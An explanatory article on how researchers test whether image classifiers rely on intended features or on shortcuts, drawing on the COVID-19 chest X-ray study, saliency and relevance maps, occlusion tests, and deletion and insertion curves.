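# Testing whether a neural network relies on the features its developers intend

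## What it means for a network to rely on a feature

Feature reliance is the degree to which a neural network's output depends on a particular property of its input. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training runs the function on examples and gradually adjusts the weights to bring its outputs closer to the right answers. It does not check how the network reaches those answers. If the lungs in an X-ray and the lettering in its corner both indicate the right diagnosis in every training example, training does not specifically favor using the lungs.

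A feature is any property of the input that can carry information about the answer, such as an object's outline, its background or a word. An intended feature is one that the developers want the network to base its answer on. A shortcut is an unintended feature that predicts the answer in the training data but stops predicting it when conditions change. To find out which features a network relies on, researchers remove or alter one feature, hold the rest fixed, and measure how the output changes.

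### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

In 2020 several research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks the same way to find out what such networks learn (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021).

They assembled two datasets. Dataset I was put together in the same way as the data for the published models. It combined 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from one American hospital, the NIH Clinical Center, with 408 X-rays from an online repository that had gathered them from scientific papers and websites. Of those 408, 312 showed patients with COVID-19. Dataset II looked safer because all its X-rays came from the region of Valencia in Spain, with 96,270 negative ones from a single hospital and 1,596 positive ones from the regional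 hospital system.

DeGrave and colleagues measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen positive image a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking yields 1. Networks trained on Dataset I reached 0.992 on new images from Dataset I and 0.76 on Dataset II. Networks trained on Dataset II reached 0.995 on new images from Dataset II and 0.70 on Dataset I. For the networks trained on Dataset I, the margin over guessing fell from 0.49 to 0.26, so they lost about half of it on images from a new hospital.

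The researchers tested two more benign explanations for the performance gap. Simpler models showed a gap at least as large, which counts against the explanation that the network was too complex and had fitted accidents of the data. The task might also have changed, since X-rays in scientific papers tend to show visible disease while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. The researchers therefore relabelled the Spanish images, counting one as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. This raised the external AUC from 0.70 to 0.74, leaving most of the gap. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek said that the choice of architecture had limited impact, while better data had a sizable impact.

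To find the shortcuts, the team used saliency maps, which score each pixel by its influence on the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows that authors had drawn on published figures, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. The team also trained an image-generating network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. This network changed the opacity of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added and removed side markers and altered the image borders.

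A map of influential pixels only suggests which features a network relies on, so the researchers tested this by editing the X-rays. They took one positive and one negative image and swapped the printed letters that mark the side of the body. The score for COVID-19, on a log-odds scale, fell from 10.00 to 4.37 in the positive image and rose from −13.86 to −0.01 in the negative one. For the negative image, this raised the predicted probability from about one in a million to about 50%. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. By the reported p-values, none of these lowered the positive image's score as much, and only four raised the negative image's score more. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tend to be in the positive X-rays, raised the score by about 6.5. Because these tests edited single images, they are stronger evidence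 that the networks could use such features than of how often they did.

### Why a good test score leaves the question open

A rule that ignores the patient and labels an X-ray positive if it comes from the online repository would catch all 312 positives in Dataset I and mislabel 96 of the 112,216 negatives, for an AUC above 0.999. The trained networks had a lower AUC, 0.992 on held-out images from Dataset I, so that result does not show whether a network detects disease or the source of the file.

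*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance when the arrangement changed, because it had learned to classify by location. At least three rules fit the training pictures equally well: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Test sets usually come from the same distribution as the training set (i.i.d. testing). Such a test set contains the same coincidences, so all three rules do well on it.

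Data from another source can show which rule a network uses, provided that the rules give different answers on that data. On pictures with random sizes, a network that counts pixels would fail, while one that uses location would still work. In medicine, the usual check is to test the network at another hospital, and this has caught real failures. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) examined 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the network had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and predicted pneumonia reasonably well by combining that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. *Assessing clinical applicability of COVID-19 detection in chest radiography with deep learning* reports the same pattern for COVID-19. Models did best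 when their training data included X-rays from the dataset they were tested on, and in those cases they even outscored radiologists.

An external test can also miss reliance on an unintended feature if that feature helps predict the label in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues found that the difference in how patients were positioned was present in both of their datasets, so a network that relied on it would keep some of its accuracy on the external test. Sex could be another such feature. In both datasets, the share of women was about eight percentage points lower in the positive source than in the negative source, so a network that used sex would have a slightly higher AUC on both the internal and external tests.

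The researchers concluded from this that only a minority of their networks' performance came from genuine signs of disease. The evidence seems to support the direction of that conclusion, but the share is a guess because they did not work out how much of the remaining 0.26 depended on positioning or sex.

### Layers, activations and logits

The X-ray networks are classifiers, which take an input and return a score for each of a fixed set of classes. They compute these scores through a series of layers. Each layer uses its weights to combine the previous layer's numbers into new ones, called activations. The activations change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

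The last layer produces one raw score per class, called the logit and written z_c for class c. If each class is a separate yes-or-no question, as in the X-ray networks, the probability of class c is 1/(1 + e^(−z_c)). The logit is then the log-odds in the marker experiment, and a logit of 0 means a probability of 50%. If exactly one class can be right, the softmax formula gives the probability of class c as e^(z_c) divided by the sum of e^(z_k) over all classes k.

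A network's design affects which shortcuts it can learn. A convolutional network, such as the DenseNet-121 that DeGrave and colleagues used, slides small filters across the image, applying the same weights at every position. A unit in an early layer depends only on a small neighbourhood of pixels, while units in later layers depend on wider regions. Geirhos and colleagues trained a network without such filters, and it learned to tell stars from moons by their location in the image. They say a convolutional network could not have learned this rule.

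A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are small patches of an image or fragments of words. In every layer, an operation called attention lets each token take in information from other tokens, in amounts that depend on the tokens' content, so even distant parts of an image can interact from the first layer on. Large language models are also transformers, and they output a logit for every token that might come next.

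### A measure of reliance

Let x be an input, q a feature of it and c the class that the network predicts for x. The network's reliance on q for this input is

D = z_c(x) − z_c(x without q).

Suppose a network gives an X-ray a COVID-19 logit of 2.0, which is a probability of 88%. Removing only the side marker lowers the logit to −1.0, or 27%, so D = 2.0 − (−1.0) = 3.0 for the marker. Removing only the cloudy area in the lung lowers the logit to 1.5, or 82%, so D = 0.5. On this image the network relies far more on the marker than on the disease, even though its answer was correct. A negative D would mean that the feature had lowered the logit for the class.

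We use logits because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1. When the swap removed the marker from the positive X-ray, the logit dropped by 5.63, but the probability only fell from 99.995% to about 98.7%. Under softmax, though, adding the same amount to every class's logit changes no probability, so a shift in z_c matters little if the other classes' logits shift with it.

A tester can create the formula's "x without q" by covering a region of the image (occlusion), weakening one type of feature everywhere (suppression), or removing part of the internal activity (ablation), and these methods may give different values of D. The marker swap instead replaced one marker with another that pointed the opposite way, so 5.63 combines the effects of removing one feature and adding a second. D also depends on what else is in the input. If a marker and an arrow are each enough to keep the score high,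 removing either one alone gives a D near zero, even though the network depends on the pair.

### Prediction, encoding, reliance and preference

Four claims about a feature are easy to confuse. One is that the feature predicts the answer. This claim is about the data, so anyone can check it without a network. In Dataset I, for example, the style of the side marker predicts the diagnosis.

A network encodes a feature when its activations contain information about that feature. The standard check is a probe, a small classifier trained to recover the feature from the activations. A successful probe does not show that the output depends on the feature. For example, a network may carry information about a patient's sex through several layers without using it in the diagnosis.

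Showing that a network relies on a feature requires an intervention, such as editing the X-rays. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to predict patient sex from the X-ray and got an AUC of at least 0.949, even at the other hospitals. This shows that such networks can extract sex from an X-ray, but not that the COVID-19 networks relied on it. The paper claims only that they could have.

A network prefers one feature over another if its answer follows that feature when the two indicate different answers. Researchers study preference with inputs that create this situation, called cue conflict. The positive X-ray with the negative marker was an accidental example. The marker lowered the logit a long way, so the network relied on it, but the logit was still firmly positive at 4.37, so the rest of the image outweighed the marker. The rest of the image included the edges and the shoulders as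 well as the lungs, so this result is no evidence that the network prefers the lungs. A network can rely on a feature even when its answer goes against that feature, and a test that records only the final answer would miss the reliance.

### Why training favours shortcuts

Training may settle on a shortcut even when the intended feature predicts the answer better. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) explains why by distinguishing a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the right label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it from the input.

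Their experiments used artificial data with two features and two classes. The "core" feature gave the right class 90% of the time. The shortcut was less predictive in most runs, and the researchers made it more available by multiplying its contribution to the input. Some use of a weaker feature can be good statistics when the two are correlated, so they compared each network with the best possible classifier for the same data and counted only the excess, on a scale from −1 to 1. (Their "reliance" compares the pull of the two features on the network's decisions, which is closer to preference than to D.)

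When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the one that was more available. When the difference in availability was large enough, they did so even if that feature was less predictive, and in one such case the excess was 0.53. Deeper networks were more biased. Linear networks, whose layers only add and scale, had almost no bias, but a single layer with a standard nonlinear step was enough to produce it.

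The effect also appeared in simple pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, where availability was just the object's size. ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, relied more on the larger object's colour even when the smaller object's colour was more predictive. This may partly explain why networks so often rely on the background, which fills most of a photograph, rather than the object in front. Hermann and colleagues also call shortcut bias an inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures, but their proof covers two-layer networks under several simplifying approximations and doesn't establish that the bias is inevitable in the large networks now in use.

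### The dispute over what counts as a shortcut

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, observe that the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut. For Geirhos and colleagues, a shortcut works on data like the training data but fails on other data. Other researchers define it as a feature whose link to the label is not causal, and still others as a feature that tiny deliberate changes to the input can disrupt.

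Li and colleagues propose a definition that compares how much a model relies on each of two features. Suppose a model is shown digits in red or green and must say whether each digit is below 5. The definition uses one set of image pairs that differ in colour but have the same label, and another set that have the same colour but differ in label. The model's score on each set is how often it gives both images the same answer, minus how often they have the same label. The shortcut bias is half the difference between the two scores. A model that relies only on colour scores −1 on the first set and +1 on the second, so its bias is 1. A model that relies only on the digit scores 0 on both and has no bias.

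This can be calculated, but it is very broad. Li and colleagues prove that if the task has a feature that is always correct, any model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has a shortcut relative to it. But their definition lets almost any two-valued property of the input count as a feature, possibly including the model's own answer. If the model's answer does count, "shortcut" comes close to meaning "pattern of errors".

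The choice of definition matters for features like the height of the shoulders in the X-rays, which correlated with COVID-19 in both of DeGrave's datasets. By the test of failure, shoulder height is not a shortcut until someone finds a hospital where the correlation fails, but by the causal definition it already was one. A radiologist would reject it without using either definition, because shoulder height is no sign of infection. That knowledge comes from medicine and cannot be learned from the X-rays and their labels.

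## Stating the intended use and listing the likely shortcuts

The statement "the network should look at the lung" is too vague to test. A network could respond to the lung's size, its position in the image, or the cloudiness that a radiologist reads as a sign of infection, and the developers want only the last. The statement also doesn't specify how much the side marker may influence the output. To make it testable, the developers have to name each feature, specify an edit that changes it, and give an acceptable range for the resulting change in output. For example, they could require that replacing the cloudy area with healthy tissue lowers the COVID-19 logit by at least 2, and that swapping the side marker changes it by less than 0.3. The network of DeGrave and colleagues would clearly fail the marker condition.

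People have to supply these conditions. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) defines a task as the factor that people want the network to recognise once it is in use, and stresses that the data do not contain this choice. For the pictures of stars and moons, only the developers can say whether they meant the network to recognise shape or location.

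### A worked table for a bird classifier

Suppose a network identifies the species of bird in a photograph, and its developers want it to work anywhere. The test photograph shows a kingfisher on a branch above a river, with the photographer's watermark in one corner. The network has to choose exactly one species, so the useful measure is the margin, which is the logit for "kingfisher" minus the highest logit of any other species. The margin is 4.0 in the unedited photograph, and D is the drop in the margin after an edit. All the numbers are invented.

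| Feature | Status | Edit | Expected D |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole bird | Must use | Fill its place with more river and branch | More than 4.0, so "kingfisher" no longer wins |
| Blue and orange plumage | Must use | Turn the bird grey and keep its outline | At least 1.0 |
| Long bill | Must use | Shorten the bill | At least 0.5 |
| River and branch | May use | Put the same bird in front of a car park | Between 0 and 1.0 |
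| Position in the frame | Must not use | Move the bird to the other side | Between −0.3 and 0.3 |
| Watermark | Must not use | Paint it out | Between −0.3 and 0.3 |
| File compression | Must not use | Save the file at a slightly different quality | Between −0.3 and 0.3 |

The band for the forbidden features has to be wider than zero because almost any edit changes the output a little. A tester can estimate this noise by changing random patches of the same size as the feature, as DeGrave and colleagues did for the side markers.

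The row for the whole bird can reveal shortcuts that nobody has listed. If the network still outputs "kingfisher" after the bird is removed, something in the rest of the picture is enough to produce that answer. A low D for the bill alone is less worrying because the plumage may be enough without it, so the tester should also change the bill and plumage together.

Painting the watermark out of a clear photograph of a kingfisher may change the output very little even if the network relies on the watermark, because the bird alone can be enough for the network to identify it. The tester should therefore also paste the watermark onto a photograph of a sparrow and check that the logit for "kingfisher" does not rise.

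### Context and features that people cannot see

Developers are most likely to argue about the background row. A bird's plumage goes wherever the bird goes, unlike the river behind it, and this difference is more useful than whether either one causes the label. Mucsányi and colleagues do define a causal cue as one that causes the label, and they give the highway behind a car as an example of a spurious cue. Their definition fits birds poorly because plumage does not cause a bird to be a kingfisher. If anything, being a kingfisher causes both the plumage and, through the bird's diet, the presence of a river in the background.

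How much this matters depends on the use. Birdwatchers rely on place and season to separate species that look alike, so an app for visitors to a nature reserve could reasonably do the same. But a survey looking for birds outside their normal range would miss those birds if its model relied on the background, so its developers should move the background to "must not use". *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) defines a spurious signal as one that encodes the answer but has no meaningful connection to the process that generates the data. It adds that judging this ultimately takes domain expertise, which seems right, since the definition depends largely on what counts as "meaningful".

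Some features are hard to list because people cannot see them. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) notes that networks can classify a person's sex and race from brain scans, although clinicians generally cannot identify the features involved. Nobody can say under which conditions such a feature will keep working, which is a reason not to let a network rely on it even if it predicts the answer.

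Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found a shortcut in a simple detector of manufacturing defects. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions, and researchers use the name for shortcuts.) The detector compares the pixels of a photograph with those of flawless products. Its F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms and is 1 at best, was 0.92. The team then switched to a resizing method that improved image quality and smoothed out very fine detail. The F1 score fell to 0.80, and the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%. The detector had relied partly on fine detail that the old resizing method left in the files.

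An invisible feature is not necessarily a shortcut, because a network might pick up faint patterns in tissue that radiologists have never learned to see. A sensible policy is to keep such a feature off the permitted list until it has held up across different scanners and ways of processing the files.

### Looking at how the data came together

The easiest way to find candidate shortcuts is to train a simple model to predict the label from the records about each image, such as the hospital, the scanner and the date, without using the image or the network being tested. If this model predicts the label well, any visible trace of those records in the image is a candidate for the forbidden list. In DeGrave's first dataset, the source of the file alone predicted the diagnosis almost perfectly. The scanner is also a realistic candidate, because Adebayo and colleagues cite a network for detecting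 hip fractures that relied on the scanner type.

Records of where data came from also help after training. Kauffmann and colleagues combined 2,597 X-rays from the NIH with 535 from an online collection of COVID-19 images. They passed the images through PubMedCLIP, a network already trained on a large collection of medical images, and trained a classifier on its output. The classifier reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. Splitting the results by source revealed a difference that this average did not show. The classifier classified every NIH image correctly but reached 75.2% accuracy on the online collection, where it labelled 40% of the negative images as positive.

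This kind of check can find only shortcuts based on information in the records. Records usually don't show whether a photograph has a watermark, for example, so testers also need ways to search the images.

### What an attribution map is

The saliency maps in the X-ray study are a kind of attribution map, which scores each part of an input by its contribution to one output. Researchers compute attribution maps in several ways, and the meaning of the scores depends on the method.

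A gradient map shows how much the output would change if each pixel changed by a tiny amount. A perturbation map shows how much the output changes after the tester removes or alters a patch. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead divides the output among the pixels. It starts with the output value and moves backwards through the layers, and at each step it gives unit i the relevance

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) R_j.

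Here z_ij is what unit i contributed to unit j in the next layer. If a unit has a relevance of 2.0 and received contributions of 3 and 1 from two earlier units, LRP passes 1.5 back to the first and 0.5 to the second. The pixel scores add up to the output, but they come from a rule for dividing it, so deleting a pixel with a score of 0.5 will not necessarily lower the output by 0.5.

A map also shows which part of an image the network uses, but not which property of that part. If the map highlights the kingfisher, the network may be using the bird's colour, its outline or the sharp edge between the bird and a blurred background.

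Attribution maps also depend heavily on the method used to make them. In *MAPS*, Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues (2025) applied 12 attribution methods to 11 network architectures to compare the maps with the parts of an image that people use. Maps of the same network made with different methods differed far more than maps made with one method from separately trained copies of a network. A tester who uses only one method may therefore be seeing a property of the method rather than of the network.

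### Grouping maps to find unexpected strategies

Maps have nevertheless led researchers to shortcuts they had overlooked. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with an older type of image classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. Both were very accurate on horses. The LRP maps highlighted the horse and rider for the network, but for the older classifier they highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source.

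The team then tested this by editing images. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the older classifier's score for "horse" but barely changed the network's. Adding the tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". As in the X-ray study, the researchers used the map to choose the edits.

Inspecting thousands of maps by eye is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues automated part of the work with a method called SpRAy. It computes a map for every image in a class, shrinks the maps to the same size and groups similar ones together. A person then looks at each group. For the older classifier's horse pictures, SpRAy produced four groups:

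- a horse and its rider,
- a source tag in upright pictures,
- a source tag in wide pictures,
- hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding.

The hurdles are a good example of a feature that SpRAy can find but cannot classify as permitted or forbidden.

SpRAy also revealed that the neural network had learned to use image padding as a shortcut for recognising aeroplanes. The network needed square images, so the team had padded the photographs at the borders, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had already inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing the shortcut.

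Grouping should work best when a shortcut produces a similar pattern in many images. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) notes that shortcuts often change position from image to image and may occur rarely, so it proposes adding up the scores within meaningful regions of each image and tabulating them across the dataset. Such a table can reveal a shortcut that has very little effect on accuracy.

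Kauffmann and colleagues extended the search to networks that learn without labels. Such networks don't output a diagnosis or species that could be explained, so the team traced which parts of two images make the network represent them as similar. For two COVID-positive X-rays, PubMedCLIP relied on text printed on both. CLIP, a general-purpose network that matches images with text, relied on a logo when it compared two garbage trucks. Pasting this logo onto every truck picture lowered the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP from 85.0% to 80.5%. Developers build many classifiers on the same network, so this kind of shortcut can spread. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported such effects in detectors of unusual images, although Kauffmann and colleagues describe their work as the first to show them in unsupervised learning.

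### Comparing patches inside and outside the object

*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) replaces visual inspection with a ratio. The method works because a transformer can process an image with some tokens left out. It splits each photograph into 196 patches, leaves out one patch at a time, and records the drop in the probability of the right class. It then divides the largest drop outside a hand-drawn box around the object by the largest drop inside it. If the largest drop is 0.12 outside the box and 0.04 inside, the ratio is 3. A ratio above 1 means the most influential patch lies outside the box.

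The team compared three networks with the same architecture on 26,317 photographs that all three classified correctly. The photographs came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The mean ratio was 0.64 for a network trained on labels. For two networks first trained without labels, it was 0.68 with the MAE training method and 0.35 with DINO. Space bars, pucks and ping-pong balls were the three classes with the highest ratios in every network. The team's method also flagged photographs with watermarks.

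A puck may fill only one patch of a photograph full of ice and players, so a high ratio there may just mean that the network uses context. The size of the box also affects the ratio directly, because when an object covers 20 patches, the largest of the 176 values outside it will often exceed the largest of the 20 inside by chance. This may partly explain why the network trained on labels had a mean ratio of 0.88 for the smallest objects and 0.51 for the largest. Kang and colleagues present the box as only a stand-in for the intended features, and they have not checked the ratio against known shortcuts. The ratio is best used to decide which classes a person should inspect.

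### Whether maps reveal a shortcut nobody suspects

A source tag is easy to recognise as a shortcut once a map highlights it. Searches for shortcuts are often limited to known ones. In text classification, for example, detection methods tend to use shortcuts that earlier papers have reported, according to *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025).

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations help someone who does not know what to look for. They planted shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. Each shortcut appeared with only one class and was one of three kinds: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then added the shortcut to images that a network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as reliant on the shortcut if it moved more than 85% of these images to the shortcut's class, and as normal if it moved less than 10%.

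When the test image contained the tag, the maps did highlight it. On the hand X-rays, their similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81, where 1 means identical. But the maps of normal networks, which ignored the tag, also scored 0.46 to 0.61. A tester who saw the tag highlighted could therefore easily conclude that a normal network relied on it. None of the map methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

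The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only one group was warned about possible shortcuts. The participants saw a map made with SmoothGrad (a gradient method), a score from TCAV (which measures how far a prediction depends on a concept that the tester has defined), the most influential training images, or no explanation. The median answers were:

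| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, the explanations lowered the median for the shortcut model from 4 to 3, so they seem to have made people less confident. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and only people given both a warning and TCAV went below it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these explanations can confirm a visible shortcut that the tester already suspects. To do this with a map, the tester should compute it on images that contain the suspected shortcut, for the class that the shortcut goes with.

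Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the similarity measures are hard to interpret. In their check, maps of random noise got nearly the same scores as ideal maps. They replaced the human reader with a classifier that guesses from one map whether the network relies on a shortcut. For each of three planted shortcuts, they trained 100 reliant and 100 normal networks on simple computer-generated shapes. They used 140 of these 200 networks to train the classifier and the other 60 to test it.

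The classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of shapes and at least 98% of the time on the other, where guessing would give 50%. On the second set, it did as well even on images from unrelated classes that did not contain the shortcut. People could see nothing unusual in the maps for those images, so the maps contain information that people miss. However, the classifier had learned from 70 networks with exactly the shortcut it then had to detect, and someone testing for an unknown shortcut has no such examples.

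A cruder map, showing only how much of each prediction comes from the image and how much from the text, may be easier to use. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) presents a method for estimating these shares in networks that take both. A marker planted in the images raised the image's average share from 39.6% to 74.9%, and a planted line of text beginning with "Site:" raised the text's share from 41.2% to 72.9%. At one threshold, the method flagged every image shortcut and 73.8% of the text shortcuts without a false alarm. At a looser threshold, it flagged 81.0% of the text shortcuts, but also 4.4% and 6.7% of clean inputs in the two datasets. The samples were small, and the shortcut cases only included inputs on which the network had verifiably followed the shortcut. An unusually high text share also only narrows the search to the text, and a network that is supposed to rely mostly on the text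 would have a high share without any shortcut.

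## Covering parts of the input

The simplest way to test whether a network relies on part of an image is to cover that part and run the network again. This method, called occlusion, needs only the network's inputs and outputs, so it works even when the weights are secret. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) used it to test whether an image classifier locates the object or just uses the scene around it.

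### Sliding a patch across the image

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on the unedited image and record its score for one class, usually the class it predicts.
2. Cover a square in the top left corner with plain grey, run the network again and record how much the score drops.
3. Move the square along by a fixed number of pixels, called the stride, and repeat until it has covered the whole image.
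4. Draw the drops as a map. Where squares overlap, give each pixel the average drop over all the squares that covered it.

One of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs shows a Pomeranian with a ball. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply and the network classified the image as "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the most active group of units in the fifth layer responded to the lettering, but the class score was most sensitive to the wheel, so the network relied more on the wheel even though it encoded the lettering strongly. Zeiler and Fergus conclude from three such photographs that the network does locate objects. Three photographs are enough to show that it can do this, but not to establish how often it does.

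The size of the patch limits what the test can detect. If the patch is smaller than the object, the network may recognise the object from the part still visible, so the map can be nearly blank over something important. A patch much larger than the feature also covers neighbouring features, and the map no longer separates them.

The stride mainly affects the detail of the map and the amount of computation. For a square image W pixels wide, a patch k pixels wide and a stride of s, the patch takes ((W − k)/s + 1)² positions, and the network runs once for each position. With W = 224 and k = 32, a stride of 32 takes 49 runs, a stride of 8 takes 625 and a stride of 1 takes 37,249.

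People are poor at predicting what these runs would show. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) found the two positions of a 90 by 90 patch that left one unit inside a network most and least active. They then asked people which of the two covered images activated the unit more. People were right 60% of the time without help and 66% to 68% after seeing examples of what the unit responds to, compared with 50% for random guessing. This is a good reason to measure the drop instead of judging it by eye, although a classifier's final score may be easier to predict than the activity of an inner unit. Zimmermann and colleagues also note that a patch of fixed size and shape can only roughly cover the part that matters.

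### Necessity and sufficiency

A large drop shows that the network needed the region, given everything else in the image, but not what the network would do with the region alone. Let f(S) be the score when only the regions in the set S are visible, and let N be the whole image. A region R is necessary to the extent that f(N) − f(N without R), the D defined earlier, is large, and sufficient to the extent that f(R) is close to f(N).

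Suppose a network outputs "kingfisher" both when the tester covers everything except the bird and when the tester covers only the bird. The bird is sufficient but not necessary, because the river and branch are sufficient too. Developers who tested the network only with the background covered would approve it, although it would probably report kingfishers on empty rivers. A forbidden feature should therefore be neither necessary nor sufficient. For the bird classifier, the sparrow photograph tests whether the watermark is sufficient, and painting out the watermark tests whether it is necessary.

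A tester can also search for the smallest region with either property. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) treats the two searches as separate problems and notes that both are NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves them exactly in a reasonable time for large images. Practical methods find small regions that may not be the smallest.

### Deletion and insertion curves

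In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) used the two questions to grade attribution maps. For the deletion curve, the tester removes pixels from the most to the least important according to the map, and plots the probability of the class against the fraction removed. For the insertion curve, the tester starts with a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order. A good map has a small area under the deletion curve and a large one under the insertion curve.

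For example, suppose the probability starts at 0.90 and falls to 0.30, 0.10, 0 and 0 as the tester removes each quarter of the pixels. The area under this curve is about 0.21. If removing pixels in another map's order gives 0.80, 0.60, 0.30 and 0, the area is about 0.54, so that map is worse at identifying the pixels the network relies on. Petsiuk and colleagues insert pixels into a blurred image because sharp-edged shapes on a plain canvas can look like objects. For instance, an oval piece of the image might look like a balloon.

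*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion, because deletion's early steps stay close to the real image while insertion starts far from it. Deletion favours maps that pick out a few small regions, whereas insertion favours maps that are more spread out. Changing only the grid on which the researchers computed their maps moved the insertion score from 0.402 to 0.340, so scores from different grids are hard to compare.

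Both curves measure the quality of the map, not of the network. A map that correctly highlights a hospital's marker can get an excellent deletion score even though the developers did not intend the network to rely on that marker.

### Networks that stay confident on a few scattered pixels

A set of pixels can be enough for a network to classify an image confidently even if people can't recognize anything in it. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, searched for small sets of pixels that keep a network confident. Their method, backward selection, tries covering each remaining pixel separately, then permanently covers the one that lowers the network's confidence least, and repeats. The pixels that stay uncovered longest form the set.

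They first used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. Their networks stayed at least 99% confident on subsets of pixels that averaged less than 5% of the image, or about 50 of 1,024. The table gives accuracies for ResNet20, a small convolutional network, and for four people who classified subsets from 100 images.

| Who classified what | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Network trained on full images, tested on full images | 92.52% |
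| Same network, tested on the selected 5% of pixels | 92.48% |
| Same network, tested on a random 5% | 9.98% |
| New networks trained and tested on the selected 5% | 92.49% |
| New networks trained and tested on a random 5% | 50.25% |
| People, shown the selected 5% | 19.2% |

On ImageNet, a faster version of the search covers many pixels at each step. The network Inception v3 needed an average of 9.14% of a photograph's pixels to reach 90% confidence. These pixels were often near the borders and outside the object. For a pizza, they traced the plate and the table, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky.

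Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a network finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to people. They argue that these parts contain real statistical patterns in the data, since new networks trained only on them did just as well.

This argument has a gap. The pixels were selected to preserve the original network's answer, so a new network may be able to learn to infer that answer from their arrangement. The new networks' accuracy almost exactly matches the original's, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. Random subsets cannot reveal the answer in this way. The 50.25% accuracy on them shows that even 5% of the pixels hold a good deal of information, though much less than the selected subsets suggest.

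The subsets also worked poorly on other networks. One ResNet18 classified its own subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained from a different random start, reached only 25.8% on them. Carter and colleagues infer that many different patterns are enough to solve CIFAR-10, and that training does not determine which ones a network will use.

### Whether the network used the subset

*Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022) raises the more basic objection that a subset can be sufficient even if the network did not use it. The researchers applied Carter's faster search to a vision transformer, using four random photographs and five random labels, including "gibbon" and "shovel". For every combination of photograph and label, they found a sparse subset of the photograph to which the network gave that label with more than 90% confidence. They compare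 the search to an adversarial attack, which looks for a change to the input that produces a chosen answer.

Carter and colleagues argued that their subsets differ from adversarial examples because every pixel they kept was unmodified. But covering 95% of an image is a large modification, and the search can do it in an enormous number of ways. Four photographs are a small sample, but they are enough to show that a subset can be sufficient without being what the network uses. As a control, a tester can run the same search for several wrong classes. The subset for the predicted class is much better evidence if it is clearly smaller than the subsets for the wrong ones.

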